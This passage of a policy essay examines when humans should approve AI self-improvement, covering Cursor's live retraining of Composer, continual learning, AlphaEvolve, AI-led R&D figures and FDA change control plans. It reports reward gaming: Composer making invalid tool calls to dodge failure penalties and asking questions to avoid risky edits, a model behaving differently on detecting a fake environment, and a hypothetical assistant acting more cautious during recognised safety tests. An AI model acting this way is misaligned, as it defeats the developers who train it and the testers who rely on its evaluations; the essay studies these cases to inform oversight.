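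In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its model for longer coding jobs. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says the whole cycle takes about five hours. It doesn't mention a person approving each version.

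Developers train models on real users because a simulated coding environment can imitate a computer far better than it can imitate the person giving instructions. Models also sometimes detect that an environment is simulated. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor describes a model that, when it detected that its environment was fake, behaved differently and tried tricks to get a better reward.

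Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many versions produced them.

Composer also learned to game the reward at least twice. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply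 if the engineers had not noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than on a simulated benchmark, because real users want their work done and can object when it isn't. The clarifying questions are weak evidence for this. Users have little reason to complain about a reasonable question, and the company found the problem through its own monitoring.

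GitHub improves its competing suggestion feature more slowly. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and runs each on a set of test cases. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use the models in their own work, and GitHub releases the most promising to a small share of real users. An approval rule could easily fit into that schedule, because people already compare the candidates before a release.

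It isn't clear whether Cursor still updates a model every few hours under its new owner. Its users' work still affects model weights, though more slowly. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on data that included trillions of tokens from developers' sessions with Cursor's agents.

### When the model itself keeps learning

Each version of Cursor's model stays fixed while people use it, and the company can stop the loop after any cycle. In the stricter sense of continual learning, the model keeps changing as it works. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes three levels: learning within one session, learning through stored text (such as Claude's notes) and learning that changes the system's own parameters. It excludes new versions that a company releases, because those lack "continuous and autonomous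 adaptation". Cursor's largely automated pipeline, which produces a version every five hours, comes close to that.

Forgetting is the main reason few large models learn this way. A model's knowledge is spread over shared weights, so adjusting them for a new task can worsen its performance on old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it ruined SEAL's accuracy after 100 passages. Goemans and colleagues say it is why current language models are largely static. Security is another reason. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated every time it received feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

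In *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), Google researchers proposed a design in which groups of weights update at different rates. A standard language model has, in effect, two speeds of memory. The part that processes the current text changes constantly, while the layers that store general knowledge stop changing when training ends. Nested Learning adds rates between these two, so that fast groups can absorb new information while slow ones preserve older knowledge. *HOPE*, an unofficial small-scale reproduction, has groups that update after every one, two or four chunks of text.

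Behrouz and Mirrokni built a test model called Hope, which can also modify how it updates its memory. It beat standard models of the same general kind on language and common-sense reasoning, and was better at finding facts buried in long texts, though that falls far short of learning from users for months without forgetting. *HOPE* reports that Google had not released the model's code or weights.

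Another research method, TTT-E2E, updates weights while the model is in use, and S&P Global (2026) considered it a possible path to continual learning over long texts. Taken literally, a rule requiring human approval of new weights would make a person approve changes while such a model is still reading. That would be absurd if the program discards the changes at the end of the text, since the weights would then serve as working memory. Changes that carry over to the next task are new weights in the ordinary sense.

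Some 2026 products update model weights for particular customers. Engram, founded in 2025, trains existing models on a customer's information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Engram co-founder Jack Morris warns that training on a narrow set of documents can produce nearly perfect recall but damage the model's answers to unfamiliar questions, AI Engineer reports elsewhere. Writer sells "self-evolving" models that periodically absorb recent insights into their weights, according to Radical Ventures, which has invested in the company.

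Forgetting is easier to control in narrow tasks. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data on 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting the earlier ones, which were still in production. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning. The machine-vision company MVTec has added continual learning to its commercial software, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

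Frontier general-purpose models still had frozen weights after release in March 2026, when Transformer's article appeared. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that updating weights during use will become established first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. Programming fits that description well, which may be why Cursor adopted the practice early.

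### Tests of a version that no longer exists

Safety testing normally assumes that people will use the same model that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning makes this assumption false. If a model keeps learning from its users after it is tested, they use later versions that the testers never examined, and the test report describes a version that nobody is running any more.

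The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, through six months of use with no attacker involved. CodeBot helps security researchers with legitimate work and gets better at exploiting software flaws, though nobody intended that. Users who object to its refusals usually turn out to have good reasons, so it gradually refuses less. It might also come to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

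CodeBot is hypothetical, but similar side effects have occurred in ordinary training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began to mention goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. Composer's clarifying questions are another example, which arose in live use. Later learning may be especially likely to weaken safety training, because it adjusts the same weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers now apply safety measures late enough that further training doesn't override them, an advantage they would lose if the model kept learning after release.

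More thorough testing before release might not solve the problem. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows in theory and by experiment that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably establish whether the model will stay aligned after an update.

The argument applies less fully to Cursor than to CodeBot, because Cursor can test every version before anyone uses it. But those tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle, and they check whether a version has got worse. A rule on improvements would also need tests of whether a version has become better at something dangerous. Outside testers would find it harder to keep up. If an institute took two weeks to examine one version, Cursor could release 67 more before the report was ready.

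### How small changes add up

A new version every five hours makes 8,760 / 5 = 1,752 versions a year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each scores 0.1% better than the last. After a year, the score has grown by a factor of

$$1.001^{1752} \approx 5.8$$

No single step would be noticeable. If the model answers 50% of questions correctly, the next version answers 50.05% correctly. A tester would have to put roughly eight million questions to each version to detect that difference with the usual statistical confidence. Using the same questions for both would reduce the number, but it would still be far larger than a normal benchmark.

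Real progress is unlikely to be this steady. A test score can't exceed 100%, so one that starts above about 17% has no room to grow nearly sixfold, and the training loops in the previous section often levelled off. Cursor's own figures suggest slower growth. If the 2.28% improvement in surviving edits took a month and was repeated every month, the total gain after a year would be about 31%. That would still be a large change for a product that never had a notable release.

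Training computation adds up in the same way. If an update used 10,000 data-centre chips for the full five hours, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A year of such updates would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the threshold. If the threshold applied to each training run separately, none of these updates would reach it.

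### Where approval could come in

Approving each version, the most obvious remedy, could miss a large improvement that builds up gradually. Each version looks almost identical to the one before, so a careful reviewer who compared only those two could approve all 1,752 versions in a year without noticing the sixfold gain. At an hour per version, the reviews would take 1,752 hours a year, about one full-time job, with some of the work at night. That is less labour than reviewing every note that a company's agents save, but an hour is very little time to examine a new set of weights. A longer review would slow the product down. If each approval took two days, Cursor could release only about 165 versions a year.

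Alternatively, a person could approve the training process, including the source of the data, the reward, the tests and the conditions for reverting to an earlier version. This worked reasonably well for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but that experiment ran in a sandbox and ended after 80 rounds. Live training continues indefinitely unless the approval sets an end point, and it also depends on users' behaviour, which nobody can hold fixed.

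Cursor's engineers had to change the reward after each of the two exploits, and anyone who had approved the original reward would have approved its flaws too. A new reward, like a changed evaluator in the Gödel machines, should probably require a new approval. To avoid delaying repairs, the engineers could be allowed to stop training or return to an approved version without asking anyone.

The third option is to require approval once the total change since the last *approved* version passes a set amount. If the limit were a 10% rise in score and each version raised the score by 0.1%, the model would reach the limit after 96 versions, or 20 days, and a person would make about 18 decisions a year. Each decision would concern a measurable difference, since a rise from 50% to 55% is barely detectable on a test with 1,000 questions. Some frontier developers' safety policies already count accumulated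 change. The Oxford essay proposes a similar rule, called "drift bounds", with automatic re-testing when a model moves too far from its evaluated state.

The rule would need separate limits for each dangerous capability, and others for behaviour such as refusals. A limit on the average score would not be enough, because the average could stay level while the model got worse at most tasks and much better at cyberattacks. Distance between the old and new weights would also be a poor measure, because a small change to the weights can matter more than a large one. Weekly tests would be frequent enough in the example, since the score would rise only about 3.4% between them.

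The essay warns that a model tested continuously may learn to pass the tests, because they become part of its training data. This is a serious problem for a system that learns from every conversation, but it is easier to avoid in a system like Cursor's, where the company can test a copy and keep the results out of the training data.

For a single shared model, it is probably best to both approve the process and limit the total change. Approving the process gives someone a chance to question the reward before training starts, and the limit catches gains that nobody expected.

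Human approval would be much harder to apply to separate models for each customer. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and each would change in its own way over time. At 18 approvals a year each, 1,000 such models would need 18,000. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing after every change is infeasible for such systems. They propose running copies through many simulated histories before release to map what the system could become, then using monitors to predict how each deployed copy will change. Reviewers could concentrate on the copies that seem likely to develop in ways the simulations didn't cover. The predictions may fail if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour, a possibility that Pacchiardi and colleagues take seriously.

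## AI-designed changes to the training of the next model

The cases so far involved changes to a system already in use. An AI can also change how a developer trains the next model without changing itself. The clearest early example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models and announced in May 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### How AlphaEvolve finds a better program

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the procedure:

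1. A programmer writes instructions for the task and supplies a program to start from. The programmer also supplies an evaluator, which is a second program that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks programs from its database and puts them into prompts.
3. Language models reply with changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The highest-ranking programs that work correctly join the database, and the cycle returns to step 2.

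If only the top scorers survived, the database could fill with near-copies of one idea. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by running several separate populations, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine served the same purpose, although that agent rewrote its own code, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whatever program a person gives it.

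People do more of the work than the list suggests. The user typically provides the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and a good one can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### What it changed at Google

Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and VentureBeat reports that the new rule targets this stranded capacity. According to Google Cloud, the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average.

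AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel (a small, heavily used program that runs directly on the chips) that multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found better ways to split the grids into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The second number is so much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the training. If it took up a share *f* of the original time, then

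$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.05$$

Even a kernel that took no time to run would have shortened training by only about 5%, a limit known as Amdahl's law. A 1% cut still saves about $3 million on a training run that costs $300 million.

In a third project, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip designers checked the change before putting it into an upcoming design. By 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve routinely in its infrastructure, according to daily.dev, and had applied it to the next generation of chips. One outside customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled its training speed for one kind of model.

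### Whether improving a successor is self-improvement

The Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve wrote a faster kernel but were no more capable afterwards. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, neither θ nor Σ changed, although VentureBeat wrote that AlphaEvolve had "improved the very systems that power itself". The kernel benefited the next Gemini, and AlphaEvolve itself would benefit only if Google ran it on that newer model.

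The Beijing statement also covers successors, but it refers to "creating" new AI systems, and AlphaEvolve created none. It contributed one part, a kernel, to a training run that people had decided on. Read literally, the red line doesn't seem to cover the kernel, and it also wouldn't cover an AI that redesigned every part of the training process, as long as a person started the run.

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, a summary of a proposal from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) use a stricter definition. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor with no human involvement. AlphaEvolve doesn't meet this definition. It proposed and implemented its changes, but it evaluated them with tests that people had set up, and engineers helped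 put the results to use. This is a reasonable way to classify AlphaEvolve, but the definition would make a poor trigger for requiring human approval, because a developer could avoid meeting it indefinitely by keeping one person in the process, however little that person did.

### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

Unlike AlphaEvolve, general coding agents don't need a problem whose solutions can be scored, and they now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

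The share of lines of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the eightfold figure into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

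Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Campbell (2026) covered on September 17 in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of work on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

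By August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on over 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude also did the rating, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, but slightly generous ratings would not explain such a large increase.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but that about 88% still needed a human to steer or contribute. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that the company counted a request to merge code as fully autonomous if it involved fewer than three rounds of human interaction, and only 11.9% qualified. The 91.3% is therefore the share of changes AI wrote, and the 88.1% is the share that took three or more rounds of human interaction. If both figures cover the same set of changes, AI wrote at least 79% of them with a person steering or contributing.

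The cut-off of three rounds is also a little odd as a guide to approval. A change still counts as "fully autonomous" if an engineer gives one instruction and then carefully approves the result, but not if the engineer makes three casual corrections with no real review.

In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems. Because people are part of that process, it would not meet Ginns and colleagues' stricter definition of the term.

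### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These figures measure the amount of work done, and a company could do far more work without its models improving any faster. METR tried to measure how fast the models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

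The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

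METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means progress would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. Lorica also reports that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Progress on messier work could be slower.

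Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic could disagree about the situation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

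METR's finding is useful for an approval rule because it concerns the total effect of the changes. The thousands of changes behind a doubled pace may each have looked unimportant when somebody merged them.

### Changes sorted by their distance from the model

**Speed-ups that leave the result the same** affect the model least. AlphaEvolve's kernel does the same multiplication faster, so a developer who trains on the same data for the same number of steps should get essentially the same model. Many bug fixes also belong in this category. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken people two or three days. Few would want to prolong the crashes by requiring formal approval for such a fix.

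A speed-up can still raise capability, because the developer may spend the saving on a larger run. If the speed-up cuts training time by a share *s*, the same chips can do more training in the same number of weeks:

$$C' = \frac{C}{1 - s}$$

With *s* = 0.01, training computation rises by about 1%, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.01. That is far less than the LATS scaffold's gain of over 10, although the LATS gain was much narrower. The recovered data-centre capacity could matter more than this 1% rise. If Gemini's training used a tenth of Google's computation (an invented figure) and received all of the recovered 0.7%, the run could be 7% larger.

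The kernel's effect on capability depends on whether the company later chooses a larger training run, the same run at lower cost, or the same run finished a few days early. Nobody can tell from the kernel itself which the company will choose.

Demonstrations on small problems can make such speed-ups look more dramatic than they are. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and doesn't predict speed-ups in real training. Google's engineers had presumably left much less room for improvement in Gemini's kernel.

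**Changes to data or reward** alter what the model learns. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

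Their methods did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Someone who approved a new training method based on the small experiment would have relied on an effect that partly disappears at full scale.

**Changes to the tests a model must pass** may deserve more scrutiny than a new reward, even though they leave the model's weights unchanged. A flawed reward affects the models trained with it, and a good test might catch the problem, but a weakened test can let through every later model. AI already does some of this judging. For example, Claude decides whether coding sessions at Anthropic succeeded, and it produced the ratings behind the 26% figure. If a newer Claude took over as rater and used stricter standards, that figure could fall even if nobody worked differently. A regulator who used such an index as a trigger would also have to control changes to the rater.

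**The decision to train or adopt a successor** is the only one of these changes that the Beijing wording clearly covers. Training and adopting are separate decisions, since a company can train a model and then choose not to use it. Both are rarer than code changes.

A training threshold measured in FLOP doesn't match this sorting well. A faster kernel performs the same operations in less time, so the threshold still applies to any larger run that results. But if an AI finds a training method that needs half as many operations, a model that used to take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP now takes 0.75 × 10²⁵ and falls below a threshold of 10²⁵, even though its capability is unchanged.

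### Three tiers of approval

Ginns and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which human researchers would sort an AI's expected actions by risk before it begins a research project. Routine work could go ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as changes to the next model's training process or to the evaluations used to judge it, would need a written case and human sign-off. Creating or promoting a successor would always need human sign-off.

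The main advantage of requiring human approval for only some changes is that people can spend their time on the ones that matter most. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. If people had to consider every change carefully, human reviewers would probably end up relying on Claude's review.

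AlphaEvolve's kernel is hard to place in these tiers. It is part of the training process, which suggests it needs a written case, but engineers can restore the old kernel at any time, which suggests it is routine. They can restore an old reward just as easily before a run, and after a run the trained model already exists in either case, so reversibility doesn't distinguish the kernel from a new reward. It might be better to divide changes by whether they leave the trained model the same. Engineers could check this by training one small model with the old code and another with the new, then comparing the two. Changes that passed would count as routine, and the rest would need a written case.

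Sorting actions in advance also works better when people know what kind of change the AI will propose. A person who sets AlphaEvolve to work on a kernel knows that it will return a kernel. An agent told to find out why a model is bad at chemistry might propose new data, a new reward or a new test, and the researchers would have to revise their list as the agent worked.

### When routine changes add up

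One objection to exempting routine changes from approval is that many of them may add up to a major one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that self-improvement will come from compounding improvements to models, tools and the systems that connect them, rather than a single breakthrough. Anthropic likewise describes most AI progress as incremental, with breakthroughs years apart. If that is right, the exemption could let through most of the changes the rule was meant to cover.

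The objection has some force because small cuts in training time compound. After 69 successive cuts of 1%, training takes half as long, so the same chips can complete a run twice as large in the same number of weeks. An AI that found one such cut a week would halve training time in about 16 months.

However, Amdahl's law limits how much speeding up any one kernel can help, and the chips' maximum speed limits the total gain from pure speed-ups. If a training run uses 40% of that maximum, faster code can make the same arithmetic run at most 2.5 times as fast. 虎嗅网 argues more broadly that once researchers have found the easy gains, each further step takes many more experiments and much more computation. Better chips raise the speed limit, and AlphaEvolve has worked on those too, but a new chip takes years to reach a data centre. Changes that make a model learn more from each operation have no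 such limit, but they also alter the trained model, so they would fail the comparison test and need a written case.

The reviewer who approves the next model should catch much of what remains, because a larger training run appears in that model's plan. The reviewer would need a list of every change since the last approved model, including routine ones, and an estimate of their combined effect. Without both, the reviewer could miss a gradual gain, as could happen with releases as frequent as Cursor's.

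Requiring human approval for each successor model does less to address the speed of development. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the same gain in capability takes half as long, so reviewers have half as long to examine each new model. Some proposals would therefore add a waiting period before a company may use a new model for research.

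## Medical devices: approving a range of changes in advance

American companies that sell medical AI already need permission to change it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise a medical device before it can be sold, and software that reads scans or monitors patients can count as a device. The agency had authorised about 1,600 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

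The FDA authorises a specific version of a device. The manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, and for any major change in its intended use. The requirement depends on what a change might do, whichever part of the device it affects, and it covers improvements as well as changes that make the device worse.

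A model that learned from each month's patients might therefore need a new submission every month. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that such bottlenecks could keep useful improvements from reaching patients.

The FDA suggested a way to avoid this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without asking the FDA again. The device must also be safe and effective without those changes, so a company can't get a poor device authorised by promising to improve it.

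### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for AI should contain. The August 2025 edition keeps the same three.

The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a few, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a model on new data to reduce false alarms, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The description also states how often updates will come, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether software will install updates automatically. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, in which no person reviews each new version, but advises manufacturers to set clear limits on them.

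The **modification protocol** explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a new version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release that version.

The FDA wants companies to test each new version against both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original catches small losses that would each pass on their own but add up over several versions. Small gains could add up in the same way across Cursor's releases.

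The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the company makes all of them. The company writes it before the new versions exist, so it is partly a forecast.

### Changes outside the plan

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to the stated conditions and patients are too hard to judge in advance. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new review.

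Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether its staff followed the protocol. If both are true, it documents the change and releases the update. Otherwise, the ordinary trigger for a new submission applies, and a significant change probably needs one. Selling the device without that submission would generally make it legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could ask a court to order its seizure or stop its sale.

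The FDA uses hypothetical devices to show which changes need a new submission despite an approved plan. In one example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission, even though its plan listed the change. In another, a company takes software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and trains it on the same images to find collapsed lungs. The new function also needs a new submission, even though it is just as accurate as the old one.

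A third example is closer to what worries people who propose AI red lines. A company retrains a patient monitor to better detect when a patient becomes unstable. Its accuracy at that task stays the same, but it can now also predict instability before it begins. The FDA would require a new submission because nobody had planned this ability and the protocol included no method for testing it.

In that example, the manufacturer notices the new ability and wants to advertise it. A manufacturer that never noticed the ability would have no reason to submit anything.

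### Fibresolve, a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It analyses a CT scan and reports either "suggestive" of the disease or "inconclusive".

In its original review, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA found only a "small probable benefit". In a test on 300 patients, the software flagged 41% of those who had the disease (its sensitivity) and did not flag 87% of those who didn't (its specificity). Because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, the FDA required a follow-up study on modern ones.

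FDA (2025) then cleared a version with a change plan on November 7, 2025, about four months after the receipt date listed in the FDA's device database. Under the plan, Imvaria may change the model's design, train it on new data, and add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung-function results. Fibresolve must still take a CT scan as input and serve the same purpose, for patients over 22 and clinicians qualified in lung disease.

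So Imvaria can replace the weights, and even the model's architecture, without a new submission, but it needs one to offer the existing weights for a new purpose. A rule limited to new weights would require approval for the first change but not the second. The FDA considers use because a new use can bring new risks even if the model stays much the same, as in another of its invented examples, where a company wants to give software for analysing skin lesions directly to patients instead of doctors.

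For performance, the FDA requires each update to be at least "non-inferior", which means not worse by more than a set margin. The numbers appear in a paper partly written by Imvaria staff, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Sensitivity must be above 30% and specificity above 80%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. If *s* is either measure, the update passes the comparison when

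$$\text{lower confidence limit of } (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) > -10 \text{ points}$$

The lower confidence limit allows for chance, so a company with few test patients needs a better result to pass. But with enough patients, a version that was really 5 points worse could also pass.

For the first update, Imvaria added a second model that combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung-capacity result is missing, the original model takes over. On the same 300 patients, the results were:

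| Measure | Original | Update | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The update passed easily. It classified three more patients correctly in each group, which could be due to chance. In the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the only kind Fibresolve is meant for, specificity was 84.5%, but the confidence interval extended down to 76%, below the 80% mark.

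Reusing the old test makes the comparison between versions more direct, but the FDA had already doubted whether results on these scans would hold for modern ones. If Imvaria also used the same 300 patients for many later updates, it might end up choosing versions that happened to suit those patients.

Fibresolve is only one example, and Mesko's total of 1,600 devices includes those with and without plans. The FDA's database records whether each device has an authorised plan, but the public summaries can leave out trade secrets. Researchers have looked more at updates than at plans. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) grouped authorised AI devices by the updates they had received, because nobody had systematically studied how often companies updated them.

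### Could general AI systems have change plans?

The main advantage of a change plan is that a person can review a whole set of changes once. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues that regulators designed approval for a "frozen artifact", and that change plans are therefore the key to regulating medical agents that keep changing after release. The same reasoning applies outside medicine. For Cursor's live training, a change plan could combine approval of the process with a limit on the total change, so nobody would have to review each version.

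The FDA's system shows that advance approval can work as law, with penalties for companies that depart from their plans. It also shows how specific the plan must be. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

A general model is much harder to specify than a medical device. Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one kind of scan, and doctors can eventually find out whether the answer was right. People use a general model to write code, draft contracts and plan experiments, so it has no single intended use or error rate. If its developer described the intended use as "helping with tasks", almost no change would fall outside the plan. If the developer instead listed every permitted task, customers would soon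 use the model for tasks that weren't on the list.

The FDA now faces this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, FDA (2026) warns that these devices may bring "unique risks" compared with earlier AI devices. One idea is that the developer of a general model could give the agency a file about it, which makers of medical products could then rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The FDA would therefore still approve particular uses of a general model, not the model itself.

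According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the discussion paper also suggests replacing a single error rate with a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. The FDA might also expect manufacturers to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on. That would matter for change plans, because a manufacturer can't describe in advance how another company will change that model.

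None of this is settled. The paper is not even draft guidance (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and it contains 26 questions, some about AI agents. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*).

A plan for a general model would also need upper limits, even if the model had a clear purpose. The pass marks in Fibresolve's plan stop the device from getting worse but don't limit how much better it can get. An update that doubled its sensitivity would pass, and would be welcome. The Beijing red line, however, is about systems that become too capable. A plan for a general model could, for example, allow any update that left the model below a certain score on tests of cyberattack skill, and require a new approval above that score.

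Upper limits work only for abilities that somebody tests. The manufacturer of the hypothetical patient monitor noticed that the device could predict instability, but a general model could gain an ability that no test in its plan covers. Broader tests would help, and so would requiring the developer to report any new ability it finds, but the developer could still miss an ability because nobody looked for it.

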